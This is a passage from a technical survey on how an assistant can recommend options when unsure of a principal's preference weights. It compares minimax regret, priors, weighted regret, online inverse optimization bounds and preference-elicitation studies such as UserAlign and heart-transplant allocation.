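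The minimax-regret version also did well on both counts in smaller problems. Averaged over different numbers of questions, it gave a true rank of 1.7 for the average principal and 4.4 for the worst-off, compared with 2.0 and 5.6 for the best of the other methods. Vayanos and colleagues also compared the two cautious rules. On normalized scales, maximin guaranteed a score of at least 0.84 and a regret of at most 0.58, while minimax regret guaranteed 0.75 and 0.53. Choosing minimax regret for its smaller regret therefore means accepting a noticeably lower guaranteed score.

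Vayanos and colleagues' main application was housing for people experiencing homelessness. They used records of 22,165 single adults to estimate how 25 possible allocation policies would perform on 17 attributes, such as how many people would still be housed after a year and how outcomes would differ by race, age and gender. They again simulated the policymakers. When the answers contained no errors, the minimax-regret method could recommend the best policy to all 50 after seven questions. With errors, the recommended policy was always among the top six.

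If the method assumes the wrong amount of error in the answers, the consistent set becomes too narrow or too wide. In tests of this mistake, the worst-case true rank changed by about half a place on average when the method chose each question after seeing the previous answer, and by 2.4 places when it fixed all the questions in advance.

Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, tested the maximin method on 193 online workers, who compared policies for allocating scarce critical-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each person answered ten questions chosen by the method and ten random ones, then compared the two resulting recommended policies. Of the 155 who preferred one of them, 94 chose the policy based on the method's questions and 61 chose the other. Because both recommendations used maximin, the result supports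 the method's questions but can't show whether maximin was the best way to use the answers. The simulations have a similar limitation because the competing methods asked different questions.

Kleine Buening and colleagues more directly compared planning for the worst case with assuming a prior, though they studied unknown environments rather than unknown weights. They found that policies designed for the worst possible prior were more robust than policies that assumed a uniform prior.

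### Training for the worst-served preferences

Caution may cost less when the assistant will eventually be told the weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a language model that reads them in its prompt, for example as an instruction to be 80% harmless and 20% helpful. The uncertainty is about which weights users will ask for, and the designers have to decide how to divide the training among them. Earlier methods drew the weights from a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, uses an adversary that keeps moving the distribution toward the weights the model currently serves worst:

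$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\alpha\in\mathcal A}\ E_{w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J_w$ is its average weighted score when given $w$, and $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)$ is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over weights that sum to one. The adversary looks for low scores rather than large shortfalls from the best achievable score, so the method is closer to maximin than to minimax regret. The adversary also can't put all its probability on a single set of weights. Lee and colleagues chose this limit because the worst weights can change abruptly during training, and a model trained only on the current worst weights would improve for only one set of weights at a time.

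They tested the method on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Automated scorers rated its responses at eleven settings of the weights. The table gives the average weighted score and the score at the worst-served setting. Panacea is a single model trained on a fixed distribution, while Bone Soups blends several separately trained models.

| Method | Harmless/helpful: average | Worst | Humorous/helpful: average | Worst | Summaries: average | Worst |
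|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 1.32 | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.60 | −0.28 |
| Panacea | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.67 | −0.62 |
| Bone Soups | 1.12 | 0.41 | 1.23 | 0.67 | 0.65 | −0.18 |

On both assistant tasks, adversarial training had the best average and the best worst case. Only summarization looks like a trade-off, because MAESTRO's average was 0.07 below Panacea's but its worst case was 0.34 better. However, Bone Soups beat MAESTRO on both measures. Lee and colleagues note that the two summary objectives hardly conflict, so there was little to trade off.

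Panacea also feeds the weights into the model differently, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of the adversary. A fairer test replaced MAESTRO's adversary with each of three fixed distributions and changed nothing else. The distribution concentrated on balanced weights was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humor and helpfulness. The adversary matched or beat all three on both pairs.

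These results are consistent with the supplier example. A buyer who picks C can't also have A, so protecting one possible principal leaves another worse off. But a model that takes the weights as input can respond differently to each user, and extra training on neglected weights doesn't necessarily make it worse on the others.

### Rules between the average and the worst case

An assistant can compromise between trusting one distribution and guarding against every consistent weight. Each rule below picks the option that minimizes the quantity in the middle column.

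| Rule | Quantity to minimize | What the assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | $E_f[R(x,w)]$ | One distribution $f$ over the weights |
| Set of priors | $\max_{f\in\Pi} E_f[R(x,w)]$ | A set $\Pi$ of reasonable distributions |
| Tail risk | $\min_t\big\{t+\tfrac1\alpha E_f[\max(R(x,w)-t,0)]\big\}$ | $f$, and the share $\alpha$ of bad cases to focus on |
| Weighted regret | $\max_{w\in W}\mu(w)R(x,w)$ | A plausibility $\mu(w)$ from 0 to 1 for each weight |
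| Limited worst case | $\max_{w\in W,\ \lVert w-w_0\rVert\le\rho} R(x,w)$ | A best guess $w_0$ and a distance $\rho$ |

Minimizing expected regret is the same as maximizing the expected score, because the best available score doesn't depend on what the assistant picks. Under this rule, the assistant picks A for the population in which four in five principals care only about cost.

If the assistant isn't sure of the four-in-five figure, it can use a set of priors and pick the option whose highest expected regret across the set is lowest. In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, a set with one prior gives the expected-regret rule, and a set with every possible prior gives minimax regret. Suppose the share of principals who care only about cost is between 60% and 90%. A's expected regret is then at most 3.2 and C's at most 3.4, so the assistant picks A. If the share could be as low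 as 50%, A's maximum rises to 4 and C's to 3.5, so it picks C. The assistant needs only a rough idea of the population, which it might get from past customers.

Tail-risk rules use the average regret in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases, called conditional value at risk. Bayesian robust imitation learning applies this idea to the reward functions that could explain a demonstration. In the four-in-five population, the worst fifth of cases have an average regret of 8 under A and 4 under C, so an assistant that compares these averages picks C. If it uses the worst half instead, the averages are 3.2 and 3.4, and it picks A. The rule is easy to explain to a principal, but it requires a full distribution and is most sensitive to the part where the assistant has the least data.

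*When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) describes another compromise, in which the user sets a number $\lambda$ and the rule achieves at least that fraction of the prior-based rule's reduction in expected regret. In the supplier example, a lottery that picks A with probability 1/2 and C otherwise achieves half of the reduction. Expected regret falls from 3.2 to 2.4, and the largest expected regret for any one principal rises from 4 to 6.

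Halpern and Leung's weighted regret gives each hypothesis a weight instead of a probability, with 1 for the most plausible. As evidence comes in, they multiply each weight by the probability of that evidence under the hypothesis, then rescale so that the largest weight is 1 again.

Weighted regret lets the assistant use the observed choice of (7,3) over (3,7) without ruling out any weights. Suppose principals make such choices correctly nine times in ten. The observation is then nine times as likely if $w$ is above 1/2 as if it is below, so the lower weights get a plausibility of 1/9. A's largest weighted regret is 8/9, C's is 3, and the rule picks A. If the principal later makes the opposite choice, a strict consistent set would shrink to the single point $w=1/2$, as if contradictory answers had revealed the weights exactly. Under weighted regret, both halves of the range become fully plausible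 again, which describes what the assistant knows much better, and the rule returns to C with a max regret of 4.

If the principal's priorities are stable and evidence continues to accumulate, the weight on the most accurate hypothesis eventually stays near 1 while the other weights fall toward zero. The rule then gives the same answer as maximizing the expected score. Halpern and Leung warn against this kind of updating when the process generating the evidence changes, as it would if the principal's priorities shifted between choices.

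Dominitz and Manski arrive at the same formula by treating the boundary of the set of possibilities as a matter of degree. They also ask that if a rule picks an option that is best under some weights, making those weights more plausible shouldn't make it switch to one that isn't best under them. Weighted regret has this property, but multiplying scores instead of regrets by plausibility can fail badly. All five proposals have positive scores under all weights, so if the assistant gives some weights a plausibility of zero, every proposal's worst weighted score is zero. The five proposals then tie because of weights that the assistant considers impossible.

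However, the two pairs disagree about how to use evidence. Dominitz and Manski keep the plausibilities fixed and choose a complete plan for responding to any data that might arrive, which suits designers who have to commit to an algorithm before anyone uses it. An assistant that has already seen the principal's choices has no such commitment, and Dominitz and Manski acknowledge the Bayesian complaint that it shouldn't judge its decision by data that never appeared. Halpern and Leung's method, which updates the plausibilities, fits that situation better.

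The simplest rule to set up considers the worst case only within a limited range of weights around the best guess. With a best guess of 0.8 and protection against errors of up to 0.4, the range runs from 0.4 to 1. Within it, A's maximum regret is 1.6 and C's is 3, so the assistant picks A and can guarantee a regret of at most 1.6. The guarantee doesn't cover weights below 0.4, where A's regret keeps rising.

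Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, replace the hard limit with a penalty. Their system adjusts a language model's output as it writes, and an adversary raises the weight of whichever objectives the response has neglected so far. The adversary minimizes

$$\sum_k w_k \hat R_k + \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(w\,\Vert\,w^0), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w_k \propto w^0_k\, e^{-\hat R_k/\tau},$$

where $\hat R_k$ estimates how well the response has met objective $k$, $w^0$ are the weights the user stated, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the adversary has moved from them. A large $\tau$ keeps the weights close to the user's. A small one pushes nearly all the weight onto the most neglected objective. Using the suppliers' scores in place of $\hat R_k$ and a stated weight of 0.8 on cost, $\tau=5$ favours A and $\tau=4$ favours C, so a designer would need to choose $\tau$ with some care.

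Luo and colleagues tested the system on 945 requests with four equally weighted preferences each, and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. With Qwen3-8B as the underlying model, the system averaged 4.30 overall and 3.42 on the worst-met preference, compared with 4.19 and 3.23 for simply listing the preferences in the prompt. The best competing method scored 4.28 and 3.39, so the advantage was small, but there was again no sign that protecting the worst-met preference lowered the overall average. Other parts of the system also differ from these baselines, so the adversary may account for only some of the improvement.

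### Whether a prior over someone else's values is justified

Bayesians object that an assistant always knows something about what people want, and that worst-case rules discard this knowledge, as in Savage's bet on the future of car engines. They can also argue that worst-case rules don't avoid priors. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, for a finite set of possible models, the smallest maximum regret a randomized policy can achieve equals the expected regret of the best response to the worst possible prior. An assistant that minimizes maximum regret therefore acts as if it believed that prior.

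In the supplier example, this implied belief is strange because it comes from the menu rather than from evidence about the principal. With all weights possible, the best lottery picks C with probability 8/9 and B with probability 1/9. Under the matching prior, four principals in nine care only about cost and the other five care only about reliability. If supplier Z enters with its score of 13 on reliability, the share who care only about cost rises to four in seven under the worst prior. A Bayesian would not change its beliefs about the principal, because the arrival of a new supplier provides no information about them.

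A defender of minimax regret can answer that the worst prior is a mathematical by-product and that the assistant doesn't believe it. The rule's bound on regret holds whatever the principal's weights are. Dominitz and Manski think decision theory has to cover people who can't form credible probabilities. Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly say that priors for unknown environments are hard to choose from first principles without knowledge of the domain.

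Halpern and Leung give an example of how a small change in an arbitrary prior can change which action is best. A delivery robot has fallen and broken either one cupcake or ten. It can continue, go back for more, or stop and check. If it considers both cases equally likely, checking has the highest expected value. Raising the probability of one broken cupcake to 0.51 makes continuing best, and raising the probability of ten to 0.51 makes going back best. They argue that having no idea which case is true is different from believing that the two are equally likely.

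This example is weaker than it looks because the three actions have almost the same expected value, which is why the robot's choice is so sensitive. At equal odds they are within one unit of each other, on a scale where success is worth 10,000. Checking when the true probability of one broken cupcake is 0.51 loses only 99 units on average. A small error in a prior rarely does much harm. The danger is a badly wrong prior, such as one under which four in five principals care only about cost when most care only about reliability.

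Who bears the loss also matters. In the four-in-five population, an assistant that always picks A does better than one that always picks C by an average of 1.6 points per principal. But the principals who care only about reliability lose eight points every time they use it, and the others' gains don't compensate them. Their errors don't average out over repeated purchases either, because each principal's weights stay the same. A company that buys through many departments might accept this, since it receives the total. A public agency that has to justify its decisions to each person affected would have more reason to prefer C.

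A prior is easiest to defend when it comes from records of similar principals making similar choices on the same scales. An assistant that has such records but still applies plain minimax regret gives up value to protect against principals it may never meet. Without such records, a uniform prior is no more neutral than a worst-case rule, because both depend on the scoring scales. With or without records, the assistant can calculate the recommendations from the prior and from minimax regret before choosing between them. When the recommendations agree, as they do in the supplier example if all weights are equally likely, the choice of method doesn't affect the principal. When they differ, the assistant can show the principal what they would give up under each, or ask a question whose answer would make one clearly right.

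## How regret falls as the principal reveals more

An assistant learns about a principal's weights either by watching choices the principal makes anyway or by asking questions. Watching takes none of the principal's time, but only asking lets the assistant pick the menus. Researchers usually judge watching by total regret over a long run of recommendations, and asking by the number of answers needed to reach a good recommendation.

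### A guarantee for a menu the assistant hasn't seen

Suppose the assistant has a fixed record of choices and will soon have to recommend something from a new menu. It can't compute max regret yet because it doesn't know the options. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021), in *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, worked out how large the regret could be on the worst possible menu. Their assistant chooses one guess at the weights before seeing the menu and recommends whichever option scores highest under it. The guess $g$ and the true weights $w^*$ both have unit length, meaning the squares of each vector's entries sum to one, and no two options are more than one unit apart.

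Let $\delta$ be the principal's best option minus the recommended one. The recommended option is the best under $g$, so $g\cdot\delta$ can't be positive, and the regret is $w^*\cdot\delta$. If the angle $\theta$ between the guess and the true weights is less than 90 degrees, the worst $\delta$ is at right angles to the guess, and

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le 1,\; g\cdot\delta\le 0} w^*\cdot\delta \;=\; \sin\theta .$$

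For larger angles the regret can reach one, the most that any menu of this size allows.

The safest guess therefore minimizes the largest angle to any weights in the consistent set. This guess is the axis of the narrowest circular cone that has its tip at the origin and contains the consistent set. If the angle $\alpha$ between the cone's axis and its side is less than 90 degrees, regret on any new menu is at most $\sin\alpha$. Besbes and colleagues show that for every angle there is a consistent set on which no rule can guarantee less regret.

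With two objectives, the possible directions run from 0 degrees (only cost matters) to 90 degrees (only reliability matters). Before the principal has chosen anything, the cone's angle is 45 degrees and the bound is 0.71. The observed choice of (7,3) over (3,7) rules out everything above 45 degrees, which cuts the cone's angle to 22.5 degrees and the bound to 0.38. The axis now corresponds to a weight on cost of 0.71. No single recommendation can guarantee regret below 0.38, because a menu can contain two options that score equally at the axis. Whichever one the assistant picks, a principal whose weights lie at one edge of the cone has a regret of 0.38. In the earlier example with three objectives, two observed choices cut the angle from 54.7 to 27.6 degrees and the bound from 0.82 to 0.46.

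The bound has to hold for every menu, so it is pessimistic for most of them. The five supplier proposals are up to 11.3 points apart, which makes the bound 4.3 points after the observed choice. A's actual maximum regret, measured with the same unit-length weights, is about 0.7 points.

### How an assistant can lose steadily and learn nothing

Besbes and colleagues prove that repeating this rule, redrawing the cone after every choice, can make regret grow in proportion to the number of recommendations.

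The failure needs at least three objectives. Suppose the consistent set looks like a half-disc in a cross-section of the cone. The smallest circle around a half-disc is centred at the midpoint of the straight edge, so the assistant's guess is on the border of the consistent set. A menu then offers two options that almost tie under this guess, and the line of weights where they tie runs almost exactly along the straight edge. The assistant picks the option that scores slightly higher under its guess. A principal whose weights are deep inside the half-disc strongly prefers the other option and takes it. The assistant learns only that the weights are on the curved side of the straight edge, which it already knew. A series of slightly different menus can repeat the loss indefinitely.

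With two objectives this can't happen, because the guess is halfway along the remaining range and every mistake removes at least half of it. Besbes and colleagues get a similar result in higher dimensions by replacing the consistent set with a slightly larger cone whose cross-section is an ellipse. The axis of such a cone is always well inside it, so a mistake cuts the cone through the middle. The algorithm then fits a new elliptical cone around what is left. With three objectives, each update shrinks the ellipse's area by at least 22%.

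An ellipse can lose area and still grow longer in one direction, which would make the guarantee worse. The algorithm avoids this by skipping the update when it can show that the latest mistake added less than a small threshold to the regret. If the threshold is $d/T$ for $d$ objectives and $T$ recommendations, the ignored mistakes add at most $d$ in total. The total regret is then of order $d^2\log T$ if the assistant starts with a cone narrower than a half-space, as it does when all weights are non-negative. Otherwise, it is of order $d^4\log T$.

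### Total regret over a long run of choices

These bounds belong to a problem called online inverse linear optimization. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, illustrate it with a resident who learns by watching a senior doctor. Each patient comes with a menu of treatments. The resident proposes one and then sees which one the senior doctor picks, but never hears the reasons or how bad the proposal was. If $\hat x_t$ is the proposal for patient $t$ and $x_t$ the senior doctor's choice, the total regret is

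$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w^*\cdot(x_t-\hat x_t).$$

Each menu may be chosen by an adversary who knows everything that has happened so far. The weight vector and every option have length at most 1, so a single mistake adds at most 2 to the regret.

Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider, who introduced the problem in 2017, showed that a very simple method works. The assistant keeps a guess $g_t$, recommends the best option under it, and after each mistake moves the guess a small step $\eta$ toward the difference $\delta_t = x_t-\hat x_t$. The squared distance to the true weights changes as follows:

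$$\lVert g_{t+1}-w^*\rVert^2 = \lVert g_t-w^*\rVert^2 - 2\eta\,(w^*-g_t)\cdot\delta_t + \eta^2\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2 .$$

Since $g_t\cdot\delta_t$ can't be positive, the middle term lowers the squared distance by at least $2\eta$ times the regret. The last term raises it by at most $4\eta^2$. If the initial guess is zero, the total regret is at most $1/(2\eta)+2\eta T$, which is $2\sqrt T$ for the best step size. The average regret per recommendation therefore tends to zero, but halving its bound takes four times as many choices.

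This argument uses only part of what a choice reveals. A mistake also shows that the guess and the true weights are on opposite sides of a known plane, so the assistant can discard all the candidate weights on the guess's side. Gollapudi and colleagues had the assistant guess the centre of mass of the remaining region, because any cut there removes a substantial share of the volume. The assistant can't tell a large mistake from a tiny one, so it leaves a small margin at each cut, which keeps a small ball around the true weights inside the region. Shrinking the region to the size of that ball takes on the order of $d\log T$ cuts, and the total regret is of the same order.

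However, the assistant has to remember every cut. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimate that the work per recommendation grows at least as fast as $d^5T^3$. They obtained the same $d\log T$ regret bound with an existing algorithm, the online Newton step, which stores only the current guess and a $d\times d$ table of the directions of past mistakes, so its work per recommendation doesn't grow with $T$.

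In August 2026, Dewasurendra's *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) removed $T$ from the bound, with total regret of order $d$ however long the process continues. An earlier bound by Gollapudi and colleagues also didn't depend on $T$, but it was exponential in $d$. Three more improvements followed within about two months. Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, achieved order $d$ with a computationally efficient method. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, lowered the bound to order $\sqrt d$ with a randomized method, and Gupta and colleagues achieved order $\sqrt d$ with a deterministic, polynomial-time method.

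| Method | Total regret, up to a constant | Work per recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps (Bärmann and colleagues) | $\sqrt T$ | Proportional to $d$ |
| Centre of mass (Gollapudi and colleagues) | $d\log T$ | Grows quickly with $T$ |
| Online Newton step (Sakaue and colleagues) | $d\log T$ | About $d^2$, plus a projection |
| Multiscale hedging (Dewasurendra) | $d$ | $T$ to a power of order $d$ |
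| Variable metric (Cai and colleagues) | $d$ | About $d^2$ |
| Matrix weights (Sakaue) | $\sqrt d$ on average | $dT$ to a power of order $d$ |
| Revocable metric (Gupta and colleagues) | $\sqrt d$ | $td^2+t^2d$ at recommendation $t$ |

Most of these methods also have to find the best option under the current guess once per recommendation.

No assistant can improve on $\sqrt d$ in this setting by more than a constant factor. Suppose each weight is $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$, with its sign chosen by a coin toss. Menu $i$ offers one unit more or one unit less of objective $i$, for $i = 1, \dots, d$. Earlier choices give no information about later signs, so any assistant is wrong half the time on average and loses $2/\sqrt d$ each time it is wrong. Its expected loss after $d$ menus is therefore $\sqrt d$.

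### How the $\sqrt d$ proof works

Gupta and colleagues also keep a guess $g$ and move it after each mistake, in the direction $v$ of the principal's choice minus the recommendation, scaled to length one. The difference is that their steps are shorter in directions the assistant has already explored. A matrix $H$ records those directions:

$$H = I + \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \gamma_i\, v_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad g \leftarrow g + \alpha H^{-1} v .$$

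Each mistake adds a term to $H$, which Gupta and colleagues call a stretch, and the stretch shortens later steps along its direction.

The proof tracks the squared distance from the guess to the true weights, as measured by $H$. Each step lowers this distance by an amount roughly proportional to the loss the assistant has just incurred. The distance can't fall below zero, so the assistant can't keep losing forever unless something keeps raising the distance. The stretches do raise it, because they change how $H$ measures distance even when the guess stays the same. In Cai and colleagues' algorithm, every stretch was permanent, so each one had to be small, which made the regret larger than necessary by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

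Gupta and colleagues' algorithm removes a stretch once the guess has moved far enough along the stretch's direction from the point where the algorithm added it. Removing the stretch cancels what it added to the distance, except for an amount proportional to the loss in the round that created it, and the progress made in that round offsets this remainder. Only the stretches that are never removed still count, and together they contribute at most order $\sqrt d$. The total regret is less than $13\sqrt d$.

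For six objectives the bound on total regret is about 31, and a single mistake can add as much as 2. An assistant using this method can therefore have regret above 0.1 on at most 312 recommendations, however many it makes. Sakaue's randomized method has a proven constant of $2^{21}$, about two million, so for six objectives its guarantee is not useful for the first two and a half million recommendations.

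Even when total regret is bounded, a new menu can lead to a large mistake after a long run of good recommendations. The bound limits how often this can happen, because the assistant learns something from every large mistake. Small mistakes may continue forever, because infinitely many losses can have a finite sum.

Restricting the menus can rule that out too. Suppose the principal always picks a fixed number of items from a list, and each item has an unknown value. Each time the assistant selects wrongly, the principal's choice reveals the order of at least one pair of items that the assistant didn't know. Fifty items form 1,225 pairs, so there can be at most 1,225 mistakes. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) uses this argument for a broad class of menus that allow one item to be exchanged for another, and refines it to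 get a total regret of order $d\log d$. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (Kitaoka, 2026) proves that the number of mistakes is also finite for menus defined by whole-number constraints, as long as the principal's best option is always unique.

### When the principal's choices aren't perfect

The basic problem assumes that the principal always picks the best option under fixed weights. Sakaue's September proof needs this to be exactly true. Gupta and colleagues note that their method needs only the slightly weaker condition that the principal's choice is never worse than the assistant's recommendation under the principal's own weights. Overlooking a good option therefore doesn't break their method unless the assistant had recommended something better than what the principal chose.

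In November 2026, Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, extended the $\sqrt d$ result to principals who make real errors. If $D_T$ is the total value that the principal has lost through imperfect choices, the assistant's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt d + d^{1/4}\sqrt{D_T},$$

and the assistant doesn't have to know $D_T$. The earlier bound by Sakaue and colleagues had the same form but included $\log T$. A principal who slips at a steady rate has a $D_T$ that grows in proportion to $T$, so the guarantee goes back to growing like $\sqrt T$. The bound also compares the assistant with what the principal actually chose. Compared with the best available options, the assistant could lose up to $D_T$ more.

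Oki and Sakaue count wrong choices rather than adding up the losses they cause. For the menus they study, $C$ wrong choices multiply the regret bound by $C+1$, even if an adversary selects those choices.

The November paper also covers weights that are non-negative and sum to one. With these weights and perfect choices, its bound on total regret is of order $\log(d+1)$, far below $\sqrt d$ when there are many objectives. The coin-toss example doesn't contradict this because it needs negative weights. Some of the improvement comes from how the weights are scaled. If a principal cares equally about $d$ objectives and the weights sum to one, the weight vector has length $1/\sqrt d$, so the same loss counts for $\sqrt d$ times less than with unit-length weights.

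The same paper has a related result for an assistant that learns from the principal's answers instead of choices. The assistant estimates how much the principal values something and hears only whether the estimate was too high or too low, and some of these answers are wrong at random. The total error is of order $\sqrt d/\kappa^2$, where $\kappa$ is one minus twice the probability of a wrong answer. The factor $1/\kappa^2$ is about 1.6 if one answer in ten is wrong and 25 if four in ten are wrong.

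### Asking about the current recommendation

An assistant that can ask questions can learn about the weights without waiting for an informative menu. It could reduce its uncertainty as fast as possible by repeatedly halving the widest remaining range for a weight. The current-solution strategy instead asks only about weights that could change the recommendation. For a list of options, it asks the principal to compare the recommended option with the rival that gives the recommendation its largest possible regret.

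In the example of the five proposals, again before any observed choice, C is the best proposal if the true weight on cost is 0.55. Under the current-solution strategy, the assistant first asks the principal to compare C with its worst rival, B. The principal prefers C, so $w$ is at least 4/9. A now has the smallest max regret, so the assistant asks about A and C. The principal prefers C again, so $w$ is at most 4/7, and C is certainly the best after two questions.

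Halving the range takes four questions. The assistant asks whether $w$ is at least 1/2, then 3/4, 5/8 and 9/16, and it can be sure of C only after the last answer. The remaining range is then 0.06 wide instead of 0.13, but the extra precision doesn't change the recommendation.

Regan and Boutilier tested both strategies in 2009 on agents that act in a sequence of states. Their questions asked whether the reward for taking a certain action in a certain state was above the midpoint of its possible range. Halving picks the reward with the widest range. Their version of the current-solution strategy multiplies the width $\Delta(s,a)$ of each range by how often the recommended policy $f$ or its worst rival $g$ takes that action, and asks about the reward with the highest result:

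$$\max\{\,f(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a),\; g(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a)\,\}.$$

If neither policy ever takes an action, learning its reward can't reduce the regret between them.

The experiments used 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, giving 50 unknown rewards. Combined with minimax regret, the current-solution strategy brought max regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or less than two per reward. At that point, 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, measured by the total width of their ranges. Halving reduced the uncertainty to 15.6%, but regret fell more slowly. The current-solution strategy asked no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few important ones.

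The policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the assistant needed the rest to prove it. A principal who doesn't need a guarantee could therefore answer half as many. Regan and Boutilier also tried the same strategy with maximin policies. Minimax regret led to more useful questions, so it soon guaranteed a higher minimum return than maximin did, even though maximin is designed to maximize that minimum.

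In the computing-resources problem, which has 900 combinations of state and action, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. These questions covered only 12% of the combinations, while questions guided by maximin covered 68%. In both experiments, simulated users answered every question correctly.

### Ten comparisons for a language model

*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of question to choose among a language model's responses. Its method, UserAlign, generates a pool of 20 texts or 40 images for a user's request. A separate model describes each text by 64 numbers or each image by 512, and UserAlign assumes that the user's preference is a weighted sum of these numbers. It shows the user two responses, the one that is best under its current estimate of the weights and the one that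 would give the first the largest regret under any weights still possible. It can stop when that regret is small enough.

A version that allowed for random errors in the answers needed too many questions. UserAlign therefore treats every answer as correct and discards all weights that contradict it. If no weights are left, it uses its best estimate.

Pădurean and colleagues tested this with 960 people recruited online. Some played a character described to them, and others used their own preferences. After a fixed number of comparisons, each person compared the selected response with the model's default response. The table shows how often they preferred the selected one.

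| Task | Comparisons | UserAlign | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food advice, playing a character | 5 | 82.5% | 71.7% |
| Food advice, playing a character | 10 | 89.2% | 78.3% |
| Food advice, own preferences | 5 | 79.2% | 73.3% |
| Food advice, own preferences | 10 | 85.8% | 76.7% |
| Images, playing a character | 10 | 81.7% | 75.6% |
| Images, playing a character | 20 | 90.0% | 81.5% |
| Images, own preferences | 10 | 79.8% | 78.3% |
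| Images, own preferences | 20 | 82.4% | 79.2% |

A response picked at random from the pool won only 42% to 47% of the time, so even answers about random pairs were very useful. Choosing the pairs by regret clearly helped with food advice. For people judging images by their own taste, the advantage was 1.5 to 3.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The win rate against the default response also doesn't measure how close the selected response came to the best one in the pool.

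Ten comparisons can't determine 64 weights. Each comparison divides the space of weights with a plane, so ten comparisons produce at most 1,024 regions, and the answers narrow the weights to one of them. That was enough to choose well among 20 responses, but UserAlign starts over with each request. Pădurean and colleagues suggest using answers from earlier requests to ask fewer questions, but answers that were enough to choose from one pool may be of little help with the differences that matter in another.

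### Forty questions about heart transplants

Zilberstein and colleagues needed reusable weights because the policies available for allocating donor hearts change with medical practice, the supply of organs and the patients waiting. The six objectives in their survey described results for the whole system, such as years of life gained per donor, survival on the waiting list and the transplant rate for disadvantaged patients.

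The algorithm asks questions in two phases. In the first, each question cuts through the middle of the remaining weights, which narrows the range quickly. In the second, the algorithm takes a small sample from a list of millions of possible sets of weights and has the participant rank the sample by answering comparisons. It uses that ranking to eliminate many other sets without asking about them, and repeats the process until it has a precise estimate. In simulations with six objectives, this took fewer questions than a method based on minimax regret to reach the same accuracy.

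Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey. They answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. People who gave up did so after about eight questions, and the researchers left them out, so the results describe unusually patient participants.

Each participant then answered ten more questions chosen at random, and the estimated weights predicted 75.8% of the answers. Leaving out the pairs that participants considered too close to call raised this to 80.0%, and allowing a small margin of error raised it to 93.6%. For the 13 participants who had written explanations, the researchers also gave language models their answers and explanations. The best of these predictors was right 79.2% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum on the same group.

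Participants gave average weights of 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival while waiting and 0.04 to transport distance. Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy to maximize the score under these average weights and tested it on records of US patients and donors from April to December 2019. They compared it and the policy then in use in the US with an ideal policy based on advance knowledge of which patients and donors would arrive. The new policy achieved 95% of the ideal score, up from 66% under the existing one.

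The gap between 66% and 95% overstates what the survey contributed. A simple rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life reached 92% without using the estimated weights. The survey was still needed to show that this rule does well by the participants' standards, and the new policy improved on it mainly through higher transplant rates for disadvantaged patients. Participants also disagreed considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in the weight on waiting-list survival, so a policy that achieves 95% for the average weights may do worse for some of them.

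### Low regret on one menu and knowledge of the weights

These studies had different aims, so their numbers of questions aren't directly comparable. UserAlign had to choose one item from a short list, while Zilberstein and colleagues needed weights that would be accurate for policies nobody had designed yet. The second task is harder, and accurate weights require a minimum number of answers however the questions are chosen.

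In the supplier example, one aim can be met with little progress on the other. If the principal, after the observed choice, also prefers A to C, A's max regret among the five proposals falls to zero. But the angle of the cone around the remaining weights narrows only from 22.5 to 18.4 degrees, and the guarantee for an arbitrary new menu improves only from 0.38 to 0.32. A new supplier could therefore still put A's first place in doubt.

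Oki and Sakaue argue that regret is the right measure for an assistant that only observes choices, since choices can't reveal any part of the weights that doesn't affect them. An assistant that asks questions can decide whether to use the principal's time to lower regret or to learn the weights. For a single purchase from a known list, it should ask about the current recommendation and stop when max regret is low. If the principal will face many different menus, it makes sense to ask more questions about the weights themselves.

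## Showing the Pareto-optimal options instead of choosing

An assistant that minimizes maximum regret settles the trade-off between objectives for the principal. It can instead leave the trade-off to the principal by removing the dominated options and showing the rest. In the supplier example, it drops E and shows A, B, C and D. As long as the principal never minds having more of an objective, the list includes an option at least as good as each one removed.

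### Finding the set in a list

With two objectives, the assistant can sort the options by cost score, best first, and go down the list keeping each option that is more reliable than everything kept so far. The sorted order of the proposals is A, C, E, D, B, with reliabilities of 1, 5, 4, 6 and 9. The assistant drops E because its reliability of 4 is lower than C's 5. Sorting is the slowest step, so the running time for $n$ options grows like $n \log n$.

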